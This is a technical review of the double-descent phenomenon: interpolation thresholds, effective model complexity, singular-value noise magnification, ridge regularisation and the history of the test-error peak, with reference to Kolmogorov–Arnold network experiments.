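In a nonlinear network, the peak in test error at N = D is not at an interpolation threshold. A model with ten times as many parameters as inputs can easily fit D examples, and it can keep fitting all its examples until N approaches P. A peak in test error therefore doesn't prove that training error has just reached zero. The peak at N = D occurs because the part of the model that behaves linearly overfits the noise. It disappears without noise and is weaker with more strongly nonlinear activations. The peak at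 N = P can persist without noise, but averaging several networks or penalising large weights flattens it.

The line N = P did not predict the location of the nonlinear peak well on real images. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, the peak moved to larger N as training went on, and the value of N at the peak grew more slowly than P.

### Fits that exist and fits that training finds

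Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the interpolation threshold as the point where parameter settings with zero training error first appear. The set of these settings is thin at the threshold and typically widens into a connected, high-dimensional region above it. Training may not find these settings even when they exist.

For neural networks the difference is very large. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved that about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to fit any N examples whose inputs are reasonably well separated. A million examples would then need only some multiple of a thousand parameters. The construction stores information in the digits of extremely precise weights, and they also proved that any network this small needs such precision.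 But when Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on randomly labelled images in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, the networks could fit far fewer images than they had parameters.

The zero-error definition avoids this problem because it accounts for the training procedure. By that definition, the [2,5,1] KAN passed P = N without reaching its threshold, because its training error was still falling.

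With numerical outputs, training error rarely reaches exactly zero, so someone has to choose a tolerance for what counts as an exact fit. On clean data, that choice can determine whether a network counts as interpolating. In the earlier pykan tutorial run, the [2,1,1] network was trained on 1,000 examples and had a training RMSE of 0.0000042 with 159 coefficients and 0.0000016 with 309. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the network interpolated with fewer than a sixth as many coefficients as examples, but with a tolerance of 0.000001, it did not interpolate on any grid in that run.

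### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, wrote both the procedure and the tolerance into their definition. Let T be a training procedure, which includes the architecture, the optimiser, the number of steps and any regularisation. Its effective model complexity, or EMC, is

EMC(T) = max { n : E[training error of T on n examples] ≤ ε },

where E averages over training sets of size n from the same source. The threshold is where EMC(T) = N. Nakkiran and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and acknowledged that they had no principled way to choose it.

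In linear regression, the EMC can depend strongly on ε. Suppose the model can represent the true function and the noise has variance σ². For N > P, the expected training squared error is σ²(1 − P/N), which stays within ε as long as N ≤ P/(1 − ε/σ²). If ε is a tenth of the noise variance, the EMC is about 1.11P, close to the counting rule. As ε approaches σ², the EMC grows without limit. With no noise it is infinite for any ε, because the model recovers the true function and fits every example. The tolerance therefore has to be small compared with the noise, which is hard to achieve in experiments on clean data such as Liu and colleagues'.

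If larger models can always fit at least as many examples as smaller ones, the smallest model with an EMC of at least N is also the threshold under the zero-error definition, apart from the averaging and the tolerance in EMC. But EMC can change while the model's size stays the same. Longer training raises it, so a network can cross the threshold partway through training. Noisy labels and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) lower it, so a larger model is needed to reach the threshold.

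Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured EMC directly. They trained a network on a small sample, and if it classified every training example correctly, they reset it to new random weights and trained it on a larger sample. When a network failed, they retried with three more random seeds before accepting the result. They trained each network until it reached a minimum of the objective, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues treated EMC as partly dependent on training time. Relaxing the requirement from 100% to 98% training accuracy made no significant difference.

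The number of images a network could fit depended heavily on their labels. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but far fewer randomly labelled ones. The same network can therefore be above its threshold for one set of labels and below it for another, with P and N unchanged. Updating the weights from small random batches, rather than from the whole dataset at each step, also allowed networks to fit more correctly labelled images, but not more randomly labelled ones. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of examples a network could fit.

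Measuring the EMC of the [2,5,1] KAN would require fixing the grid size and training schedule, then training on increasingly large samples. Liu and colleagues instead kept the sample size N fixed. Each point on their curve comes from a different training procedure, as EMC defines it, because the length of training changed along with the grid.

### The threshold and the onset of overfitting

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) notes that in double descent, test error starts to rise before the threshold, as the model becomes better able to overfit. The rise can start far below the threshold. In the step-function example, test error was lowest at G = 25, and the threshold was at G = 1,000.

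Nakkiran and colleagues propose a critical interval around the threshold, within which making the training procedure more flexible may increase test error. They found that the interval's width depends on the data and the training procedure, in ways they did not fully understand. Beyond this interval, extra flexibility should reduce test error again, so zero training error is not a reliable sign of overfitting. Finding the threshold requires measuring training error.

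## Why test error peaks at the threshold

When a linear regression model has as many parameters as training examples (P = N), fitting every example exactly can turn small errors in the training outputs into large errors in the parameters. This magnification causes the peak in test error that double-descent theory predicts at the interpolation threshold. The amount of magnification depends on the features and on where the examples lie, and it does not occur in some models.

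Even a straight line shows the effect. It has two parameters, so two examples put it at the threshold. If they lie at x = 0 and x = 0.1, and the second output is too high by 0.05, the only line through both points is too steep by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Its prediction at x = 1 is therefore too high by 0.5, ten times the original error. If the second example were at x = 1 with the same error, the prediction there would be off by only 0.05, and further examples would average out some of that error.

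### Dividing by singular values

Suppose the outputs are a weighted sum of the features plus noise, y = Φw + ε, where Φ is the N-by-P feature matrix and w holds the true weights. The singular value decomposition splits Φ into at most min(N, P) separate channels. Channel i has a direction vᵢ in weight space, a direction uᵢ in the space of training outputs, and a singular value sᵢ. Moving the weights one unit along vᵢ moves the N predictions by sᵢ along uᵢ.

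Fitting reverses this. To reproduce the part of the outputs that lies along uᵢ, the weights must move along vᵢ by that amount divided by sᵢ. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, writes the minimum-norm fit in this form:

ŵ = Σᵢ (uᵢ·y / sᵢ) vᵢ.

The fit also divides the noise by the singular values. The noise component along each uᵢ has variance σ², so noise adds σ² Σᵢ 1/sᵢ² to the expected squared error of the weights, and the term from one tiny singular value can exceed all the others combined. In the straight-line example, the rows of Φ are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the singular values are 1.42 and 0.07, so the fit multiplies the noise component along u₂ by about 14.

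A small singular value means that the training examples hardly vary in some direction of feature space. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, simulated linear regression and divided the spread of the training examples along the worst such direction by the spread of fresh data. The ratio was 0.7 with fewer parameters than examples, about 0.006 at the threshold, and 1.9 with more parameters than examples. At the threshold, the model fits a steep slope to a narrow clump of points, and most fresh examples lie far outside that clump.

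### Why the smallest singular value is lowest at P = N

McKelvey proves that adding a feature can't raise the smallest singular value of Φ while P is below N, and can't lower it from P = N onwards. Below the threshold, the smallest singular value is the minimum length of Φw over unit vectors w. An extra feature adds new choices of w and keeps all the old ones, so the minimum can't rise. From P = N onwards, the smallest singular value is the minimum length of Φᵀu over unit vectors u with N entries. An extra feature adds an entry to Φᵀu, which can't make it shorter.

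The theorem shows where the minimum occurs but not how small it is. For large matrices of independent features with variance 1, the smallest singular value is about |√N − √P|, according to the Bai–Yin law from random matrix theory. With N = 100, this formula gives 2.9 at P = 50, 0.5 at P = 90, zero at P = 100 and 4.1 at P = 200. The actual value at P = N is small but not zero, because a square matrix of random numbers is almost never exactly singular.

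When the number of parameters P equals the number of training points N, only one set of weights fits the training data, including all the noise, so there is no alternative fit with smaller weights. Above the threshold, the fit still reproduces all the noise, but the minimum-norm solution can do so with smaller weights.

### The height of the peak

For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, the average of Σᵢ 1/sᵢ² has an exact formula. When P < N, the data determine each weight only through the part of its feature's column that is orthogonal to the other P − 1 columns. The column is a random vector in N dimensions and the others span P − 1 of them, so this part lies in the remaining N − P + 1 dimensions. The weight's variance is σ² divided by the squared length of this part, and this variance averages σ²/(N − P − 1). Adding up all P weights gives an average estimation error of σ²P/(N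 − P − 1).

When P = N, the leftover has only one dimension. Its squared length is 1 on average but often close to zero, so its reciprocal has an infinite average. Above the threshold, rows and columns swap roles and the noise contributes σ²N/(P − N − 1). Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) prove these formulas in *Two models of double descent for weak features* and show that the expected error is infinite at P = N − 1, N and N + 1. It is infinite because of rare, extremely bad training sets, though any particular set gives a finite error. Away from the threshold, the −1 hardly matters, and the formulas reduce to the usual approximations, σ²P/(N − P) below it and σ²N/(P − N) above it.

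The minimum-norm solution also has a bias above the threshold. N examples span only N of the P directions in feature space, and the fit sets the weights to zero in the other P − N. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the part of w in those remaining directions as invisible to the training data. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the examples span a random subspace that captures on average N/P of ‖w‖², so the bias adds ‖w‖²(1 − N/P) to the squared test error.

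The table shows the squared test error beyond the unavoidable σ², in multiples of σ². The values come from the approximations with N = 100 and a signal four times as strong as the noise, ‖w‖² = 4σ².

| P | From noise | From bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 99 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| 110 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

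The exact formula gives 10 instead of 9 at P = 90, and infinity at P = 99. The peak is narrow in relative terms, since halving or doubling P from the threshold reduces the noise term to about σ².

### Why error falls again, and how far

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains the second descent by the size of the weights. Adding columns gives the fit more ways to reproduce the same outputs, so the smallest weights that reproduce them generally shrink. If a model contains two copies of a feature, for example, each copy can carry half the weight, which halves the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights pass less of the noise on to new predictions.

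Meanwhile, the bias grows because N examples cover a shrinking share of the feature space. In the table, the total falls to 3.0 at P = 200, then climbs towards 4, the error from predicting zero everywhere. This second minimum is three times the error at P = 50. Hastie and colleagues show that when features are independent and equally scaled, and the model can represent the whole target at every size, the lowest error is always below the threshold, and a second minimum exists only if the signal is stronger than the noise.

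The added features generally have to explain more of the target for the second minimum to be lower than the first. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with a target that depends on 100 features and a model that uses a random selection of them. With N = 40, a signal of 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives a squared test error of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, infinity with 40, 0.89 with 80 and 0.67 with all 100. Models with 1 to 39 features do worse than a model with none, because the omitted features add more error than the included ones remove. The full model has the lowest error whenever the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 100/(100 − 40 − 1), or about 1.7, and here the ratio is 25.

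The order of the features can reverse this result. Belkin and colleagues also let the squared weights fall off as 1/j² and added the most useful features first. The same formula then gives the lowest error, 0.12, at about 14 features, while the error with all 100 is still 0.67. A coarse spline grid can likewise capture most of a smooth function, which affects the best grid size.

At the other extreme, Hastie and colleagues analysed features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, so each new feature helps to estimate those variables. For natural settings, test error keeps falling beyond the threshold and is lowest in the largest models.

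### A peak without noise

A peak can also appear when the outputs contain no noise. Rocks and Mehta applied linear regression to targets with a nonlinear part, which no choice of weights can represent. To the fit, this part varies from example to example in a way the features cannot predict, just as noise does. If its variance is δ², the squared test error below the threshold in their model is

(σ² + δ²) / (1 − P/N).

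With no noise and δ² = 0.01, this gives 0.02 at P = N/2 and 0.1 at P = 0.9N.

They also compared two noise-free targets at the threshold. When the target was linear, the fit closely matched the true slope in the worst-sampled direction. When they bent the target into an S-shaped curve, the fitted slope was wrong. They conclude that without noise, test error can diverge at the threshold only if the model is biased. The formulas of Belkin and colleagues give the same result, with the squared weights of the omitted features added to σ².

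*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives another case with no noise in the outputs. The outputs are determined exactly by 20 hidden variables, but the model's features are noisy mixtures of those variables, so the variables cannot be recovered perfectly from them. Test error has a large spike at P = N.

The outputs in Liu and colleagues' experiment had no noise, so on this account the fit could magnify only the part of exp(sin(πx) + y²) that the network's splines cannot represent. The squared approximation bound for cubic splines shrinks as G⁻⁸, so this part may be tiny by G ≈ 64, where P = N. The peak might therefore be small even if the magnification is large.

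Optimisation can produce a peak even when the target is noise-free and exactly linear. An exact least-squares fit then recovers the target for any P up to N, provided the features are independent, but gradient descent only approaches that fit gradually. Each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error in channel i by 1 − ηsᵢ²/N, so the error shrinks most slowly in the channel with the smallest singular value.

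*On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2021) bounds the test error of gradient descent after a fixed number of steps with a formula based on that slowest channel. With features of variance 1, η = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, by the Bai–Yin estimate, about 0.02% of the squared error in that channel remains at P = N/2, 77% at P = 0.9N and almost none at P = 2N. In the paper's simulation with 20 noise-free examples and up to 100 features, test error peaked near P = N.

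This peak is bounded, unlike the noise peak, because the error left in each channel is at most its initial error. Longer training also narrows the peak. When the outputs are noisy, stopping training early helps instead, because the slow channels also magnify noise most.

Kuzborskij and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 images from MNIST and on 1,000 from FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. The misclassification rate on test images peaked slightly at about 1,000 hidden units. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the hidden units' covariance, which corresponds to sᵢ²/N, dipped at the same width throughout training. A network of that width, with 784 input pixels, has about 795,000 parameters. The peak therefore occurred where the number of features entering the last layer equalled N, when the total parameter count P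 was far above N. Networks with three hidden layers had a deeper dip and a larger rise in test error.

### How ridge regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights to the training objective. The minimum-norm fit multiplies channel i by 1/sᵢ, whereas ridge multiplies it by sᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ). The two factors are nearly equal when sᵢ is large. As sᵢ approaches zero, 1/sᵢ grows without limit, but the ridge factor approaches zero and never exceeds 1/(2√λ). In the straight-line example, a penalty of λ = 0.1 cuts the magnification in the second channel from 14 to 0.7. Ridge also introduces bias, because it shrinks the signal along with the noise, and the fit no longer passes through every example.

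Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, derive the best penalty for independent Gaussian features of equal variance. It is λ = Pσ²/‖w‖², whatever the number of examples. Noise and bias together then add

σ² Σᵢ 1/(sᵢ² + λ)

to the squared test error for a given Φ, averaged over the direction of w. The sum runs over all P directions, with sᵢ = 0 for those the examples miss. No term can exceed σ²/λ, which equals ‖w‖²/P, so the total never exceeds ‖w‖², the error from predicting zero. An extra example cannot lower any singular value, so every term falls or stays the same. With this penalty, more data never increases the expected test error.

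For the settings in the table, the large-matrix version of this formula shows that the penalty reduces the error from 9σ² to 1.4σ² at P = 90, from 99σ² to 1.5σ² at P = 99, and from 10.4σ² to 1.7σ² at P = 110. At P = 1,000 the penalty makes almost no difference. With the penalty, the error rises steadily with P in these settings because the total signal is fixed while the number of weights to estimate grows.

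When larger models capture more of the target, test error can instead fall as size increases. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for models that use a random projection of the inputs, adding dimensions never increases expected test error with the best ridge penalty at each size. They also found that tuning the penalty could remove the peak for convolutional networks. However, they constructed a case with non-Gaussian inputs and uneven noise in which more data increases test error even with the best ridge penalty.

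Misiakiewicz and Montanari conclude that double descent is "not an intrinsic statistical phenomenon" and comes from too little regularisation. They also show that extra features provide some regularisation. Above the threshold, the minimum-norm fit performs like a ridge fit in a simpler equivalent problem, with a positive penalty even though the explicit penalty λ is zero. For independent features of equal variance, the equivalent penalty is P/N − 1, so it is zero at the threshold and 1 at P = 2N. In their hidden-variable example, the equivalent penalty is large enough in very large models that the best λ is zero.

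Regularisation can also put the lowest test error close to the threshold. Hastie and colleagues studied a model that captures only part of the target, but more of it as P grows. With the best ridge penalty, test error was lowest at around P = N, where it peaks without a penalty. The best penalty is unknown in practice, but one way to choose it is leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the fit on each example after training on the others. They prove that this method finds the best penalty in the limit of large N and P.

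### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes fixed features, squared error and an exact solution for the weights. Deep networks learn their features, so the matrix Φ changes during training. Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain that a linear model is still a good approximation if training barely moves the parameters from their random starting values. The change in the network's output is then close to a weighted sum of fixed features, one for each parameter, and gradient descent finds approximately the interpolating solution nearest the start. The approximation no longer holds for networks that learn substantially new features. Rocks and Mehta list fixed features as one of two main limits of their analysis. The other is that their training objective has a single minimum, whereas a deep network's may have many.

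A KAN with hidden layers has the same two problems. Liu and colleagues trained with L-BFGS, which speeds up learning along the slow directions, so the gradient-descent rates above do not apply directly.

A single spline on a fixed grid has fixed features, but they are not independent random numbers. Only k + 1 B-splines are nonzero at each example, so most entries of Φ are zero, and the singular values depend on where the examples fall. In the earlier example with four triangular B-splines, exactly one spline fits the data once the third example is moved from 0.3 to 0.34. But the B-spline centred on 2/3 has a height of only 0.02 at x = 0.34, so an error of 0.01 in that example's output shifts the curve at x = 2/3 by 0.5.

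Evenly spaced examples avoid this. With step functions and one example per interval, Φ is the identity matrix and every singular value is 1. The fit copies the noise without magnifying it, which is why test error in the first worked example was only twice the noise at P = N. For cubic splines with an example at each knot, the singular values lie between 1/3 and 1 away from the ends of the range, so noise grows by at most a factor of three in the coefficients. Refining a grid replaces all the B-splines with narrower ones instead of adding a column to Φ, so McKelvey's theorem about added features does not apply directly. Beyond P = N, the minimum-norm solution's behaviour between examples depends on how local the features are.

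McKelvey tested how much the choice of features matters by fitting sums of waves to ten noisy, evenly spaced samples and measuring the error halfway between them. Adding the 30 available frequencies from lowest to highest made Φ nearly singular at P = 10, and test error peaked there. Starting with ten frequencies spread evenly across the range made the columns of Φ orthogonal and its singular values equal, and the peak at P = 10 disappeared. When the target consisted of those ten waves, test error was lowest at P = N = 10. Least squares can therefore produce the minimum at the threshold that Liu and colleagues conjectured for KANs, but here that required well-placed samples and a target that the model could first represent at exactly that size.

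## Who first reported the peak

Researchers reported a peak in test error at P = N as early as 1989, thirty years before it became widely known as double descent. The early reports came from physics and pattern recognition and were about linear classifiers. The name comes from *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias-variance trade-off* (2019), in which Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and two colleagues suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked the pattern. In 2020, five researchers at Delft University of Technology responded by listing earlier papers that had described it.

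### Linear classifiers, 1989 and 1990

The classifier in these reports is the minimum-norm solution applied to two classes. It codes the classes as −1 and +1, fits those numbers by linear regression, and classifies a new example by the sign of the prediction. Physicists called it the pseudo-inverse solution, and pattern-recognition researchers call it the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant.

The first known example comes from Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989) at the French company Thomson-CSF. In *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, they described a classifier that could label nearly all its training examples correctly and still do poorly on new ones. They linked this to the spread of the eigenvalues of the training inputs' covariance matrix. Small eigenvalues correspond to the small singular values that magnify errors in the fit.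 They proposed two remedies, one linear and the other a two-layer network.

In another 1989 paper, on learning Boolean functions, the same three researchers varied the number of artificial training examples. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), this experiment already showed double descent, and the 1989 paper also showed that some regularisation helps.

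A year later, Manfred Opper and three colleagues gave the first theory of the peak. They used a method from statistical physics in which N and P both grow to infinity while their ratio stays fixed. They proved that, in particular settings, the classifier improves as soon as N/P moves away from 1.

Belkin and colleagues credit Leo Breiman and David Freedman with calculating even earlier, in 1983, the expected squared error of linear regression with Gaussian features for every P up to N. Breiman and Freedman did not consider larger models, so they found the rise in error but not the second descent.

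### More examples or more parameters

Vallet and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied N, which produces a learning curve. Most researchers studying double descent in neural networks instead fix the training set and vary P. When P is the number of input features, the result is a feature curve. Refining a KAN's grid is similar, since it raises P while N stays the same.

Both kinds of curve peak at the same ratio because the approximate error formulas for linear regression depend on P and N only through P/N. Below the threshold, dividing the top and bottom of σ²P/(N − P) by N gives σ²(P/N)/(1 − P/N). Above it, σ²N/(P − N) becomes σ²/(P/N − 1), and the bias is ‖w‖²(1 − N/P). The table repeats the earlier calculation with ‖w‖² = 4σ², but P stays at 100 and N varies. The values are squared test errors beyond the unavoidable σ², in multiples of σ².

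| N | From noise | From bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 110 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The totals for 10, 50 and 200 examples match the earlier totals for 1,000, 200 and 50 parameters, when N was 100. Going from 50 examples to 90 triples the error, so more data makes the model worse in this range.

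Sweeps over the number of examples, N, and the number of parameters, P, cross the threshold in opposite directions. As N grows, the model ends up with far more examples than parameters, and its error falls towards the noise level. As P grows, the final error depends on what the new parameters contribute. A sweep over N would be a cleaner test for KANs because, unlike a sweep over P, it doesn't change which functions the model can represent. Measuring effective model complexity also requires a sweep over N. For the [2,5,1] network with G = 50, a sweep from 200 to 3,000 examples would cross P = N.

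### Noise features and other odd remedies

Robert Duin's group at Delft studied the peak through the late 1990s. Skurichina and Duin (1999), in *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*, described the whole curve for the pseudo-Fisher discriminant. As the number of training examples, N, grows, the error on new examples falls to a minimum, rises to a maximum where N equals the number of features, and then falls again.

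Their remedy, first published in *Regularization by Adding Redundant Features* (1998), was to add features made of random noise, which improved the classifier when the training set was near the critical size. The regression formulas show how useless features can help. With 100 examples, 100 features and the signal in the table, the expected squared error is infinite. Adding 100 noise features doubles P and reduces the part of the error above σ² to about 3σ², because the minimum-norm solution can then fit the same outputs with smaller weights.

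Other remedies move the ratio away from 1. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes one method that discards some training examples and another that adds noisy copies of them. Ridge regularisation works too, but the result is very sensitive to the size of the penalty. Unlabelled examples can shrink the peak or make it worse.

Šarūnas Raudys and Duin analysed the peak in 1998 for finite training sets, with each class drawn from a Gaussian distribution. According to Viering and Loog, the analysis splits the error into roughly three terms. The first depends on how accurately the classifier estimates the class means, and the second on the dimensions that the pseudo-inverse leaves out. Both shrink as N grows. The third depends on how accurately the classifier estimates the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Below the threshold, this term grows with N because more examples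 mean more eigenvalues to estimate at once. The classifier divides by these eigenvalues, so small errors in the smallest ones have large effects.

In *Classifiers in almost empty spaces*, Duin (2000) studied problems with very few examples for their number of features. Loog and colleagues credit him with the first feature curves on real data that closely resemble the 2019 double-descent curves. He had been interested in small training sets since at least his 1995 conference paper, *Small sample size generalization* (listed in *Publications Robert P.W. Duin*). In 2000 he argued that support vector machines and subspace classifiers could get around the curse of dimensionality and give reliable results from very small samples.

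### Hughes's peaking phenomenon

Pattern-recognition researchers also use "peaking" for an older effect, which they attribute to Gordon Hughes (1968). With a fixed training set, adding features first improves a classifier and then makes it worse. The peak is in accuracy, so the error curve is a single U. In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022), Loog and Viering warn against confusing the two effects, although they note direct connections between them.

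A plot in *trunks example*, a post on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, shows both effects. Several classifiers learn from 50 examples, and the later features are almost pure noise. All the classifiers eventually get worse as features are added, which is Hughes's effect. The Fisher discriminant's error also peaks sharply at exactly 50 features, where the number of features (P) equals the number of examples (N).

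The U-shaped test error in Liu and colleagues' grid experiment resembles Hughes's effect, whose minimum has no fixed relation to P = N.

### Classifiers without a peak

Some linear classifiers do not peak at P = N. Loog and colleagues report that the linear support vector machine (SVM) had no such peak in the Delft experiments on noise features and on real data. An SVM is trained to find the boundary with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. Opper and colleagues' theory gave the same result for the perceptron of optimal stability, a closely related classifier that also maximises the margin.

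The difference arises because least squares at P = N must fit every training label, −1 or +1, exactly, and only one set of weights can do that. A maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give each prediction the right sign and a size of at least 1. The least-squares weights also meet these looser conditions, so the maximum-margin weights can never be larger, and near the threshold they are usually much smaller.

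A linear classifier also stops being able to separate its training examples at a different point from the peak. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* reports Thomas Cover's result that a linear classifier can separate every possible labelling of N examples while N is below the number of features, and still half of them when N is twice that number.

Researchers normally train KANs that learn numerical outputs on squared error, as Liu and colleagues did, so the looser conditions that protect an SVM do not apply to these KANs.

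### Neural networks and jamming

In 2017, Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe reported a peak in test error for a two-layer network that learned to imitate a similar network. The peak appeared after full training, but test error fell steadily with early stopping. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as one of the first observations of the peak in a nonlinear model.

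Spigler, Geiger and their colleagues approached the threshold through the physics of jamming, which can occur in soft particles that repel each other only when they touch. At low density the particles can all avoid contact, and their energy is zero. Above a critical density some of them have to overlap, so the energy is positive and the packing becomes rigid. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018), they argued that training a deep network involves the same kind of transition. Each training example is a constraint, the training loss corresponds to the energy, and adding examples is like packing in more particles.

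They mostly used a hinge loss, which penalises an example only if its prediction has the wrong sign or is too close to zero. The loss can therefore reach exactly zero, which makes the threshold sharp.

The analogy also gives an upper limit on the threshold. Training gets stuck at a positive loss only if the unsatisfied examples block every downhill direction in parameter space. Each example can block at most one direction, and about half of the directions would otherwise lead downhill, so getting stuck takes at least about P/2 unsatisfied examples. Since there are only N examples, training should not get stuck once P exceeds about 2N. In ReLU networks, the activation function's kink at zero also blocks some directions, which raises the limit to about 4N. This argument relies on measured properties of the curvature and is not a proof.

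Spigler and colleagues found the actual threshold by starting with a large network and shrinking it until training could no longer reach zero loss. With random inputs and labels, the parameter count at the threshold was proportional to N. When the networks classified MNIST digits as odd or even, this count was lower and grew more slowly than N.

They then trained networks with five hidden layers on up to 50,000 of these digits. As P increased, the misclassification rate on test images fell, rose to a cusp at the measured threshold, and then slowly fell again. When they divided P by its threshold value for each of three training-set sizes, the cusps lined up. When they plotted the lowest test error during training instead of the final error, the cusp disappeared. Taking the lowest error is an idealised form of early stopping, because it uses the test images to choose when to stop.

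Viering and Loog cite this work as evidence that a hinge loss does not always prevent a peak, and add that the peak typically occurs where N is larger than P. An SVM also penalises large weights, which may be why it avoided the peak in the Delft tests.

In a follow-up, the jamming group found that averaging the outputs of several networks gave the best performance near the threshold. Networks vary most there, and averaging cancels much of that variation. This is the best evidence from the early work that test error can be lowest where Liu and colleagues conjectured, but Liu and colleagues trained single KANs and did not average them.

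### Had earlier researchers overlooked it?

Loog and colleagues published their list as a letter in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the journal that had published the 2019 paper. Their case is strong for linear classifiers, where they cite learning curves from 1989, a theory from 1990 and feature curves on real data from 2000. Loog and his four colleagues all worked at Duin's university, which probably helped them to know this literature. The peak in neural networks had also been reported before 2019, by Advani and Saxe in 2017 and by Spigler and colleagues in October 2018, two months before the first version of the paper that introduced the name.

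The letter also acknowledges that the 2019 results go significantly beyond the earlier ones, because they include two-layer neural networks and random forests. In the October 2020 version of *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin and colleagues cite seven earlier works on the curve, including those of Vallet and Opper, and note that the letter "focuses on the curious peak".

Most earlier authors treated the peak as a defect to remove. In *Combining Fisher linear discriminants for dissimilarity representations* (2000), for example, Pekalska, Skurichina and Duin describe P = N as the most inconvenient case for the pseudo-Fisher discriminant. The 2019 paper was new in emphasising what happens beyond the peak, where in many cases the largest models had a lower test error than the best small ones. Duin came close to this view in 2000, but he recommended particular classifiers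 for small samples and did not propose a general rule about model size.

Common practice also kept people from seeing the second descent. According to a 37steps post, pattern-recognition researchers for many years followed a rule of thumb that the number of features should be at most half the number of examples. Anyone who followed this rule stopped well before the peak. For 25 years, the post's author taught students to avoid high-dimensional spaces, before deciding that the advice was wrong.

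## Double descent in neural networks

Neural networks can show the same peak in test error as linear regression, but less reliably. The peak is clearest when some training labels are wrong and the network trains long enough to fit them. With correct labels it may shrink to a plateau or disappear, and stopping training early usually removes it. Liu and colleagues trained their Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on noise-free outputs, so whether to expect a peak there depends on how strong the effect is without noise.

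### Random features, small networks and trees

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their experiments started with random Fourier features, a model halfway between linear regression and a neural network. The features are waves across the input space with randomly drawn directions and frequencies. Least squares fits only the weight of each wave, so the model is a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. When many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, Belkin and colleagues chose the set with the smallest norm.

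Belkin and colleagues trained a random features model on 10,000 MNIST digits. As they added features, test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features (one per training example), and then fell below its earlier minimum. At the peak, the classifier had no predictive ability. Error also peaked at 10,000 features when they trained on separate 10,000-example subsets of photographs, house numbers, speech sounds and newsgroup posts. They attribute the second descent to shrinking weights. In an illustration with ten data points, the norm of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 random features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

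Another of their experiments is closer to the KAN case. The target was a one-variable function made of many waves, and the model fitted a random selection of those waves to 256 samples. Squared test error peaked at P = N = 256 even when the outputs had no noise, because the waves missing from the model acted as noise, as in Rocks and Mehta's analysis. But B-splines, unlike waves, are local, so a spline model may not magnify errors in the same way.

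Belkin and colleagues trained every weight in networks with one hidden layer, using squared error and 4,000 images of digits. A network with 784 input pixels, H hidden units and ten outputs has P = 795H + 10 parameters. The interpolation threshold is expected where P equals the number of examples times the number of outputs, which here is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Test error peaked there. By the same rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to reach the threshold on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller, so Belkin and colleagues thought the ordinary U-shaped curve described them better.

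The training procedure changed at the threshold. Small networks are sensitive to their starting weights, so below the threshold each trained network supplied the starting weights for the next larger one, and only the added units started from random values. Training for these networks stopped when every digit was classified correctly, or after 6,000 passes through the data (epochs). Above the threshold, every network started from random weights and trained for the full 6,000 epochs. The turn in the curve could therefore have come partly from the change of procedure. When the MNIST experiment was repeated as a check, with random starting weights at every size, the results varied much more and training error no longer fell steadily, but the peak was still visible.

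Reusing weights in this way closely resembles grid extension. Belkin and colleagues also warn that the peak is narrow, and that testing a set of sizes that skips it makes it seem that larger networks are simply better. This warning applies to grid sweeps too.

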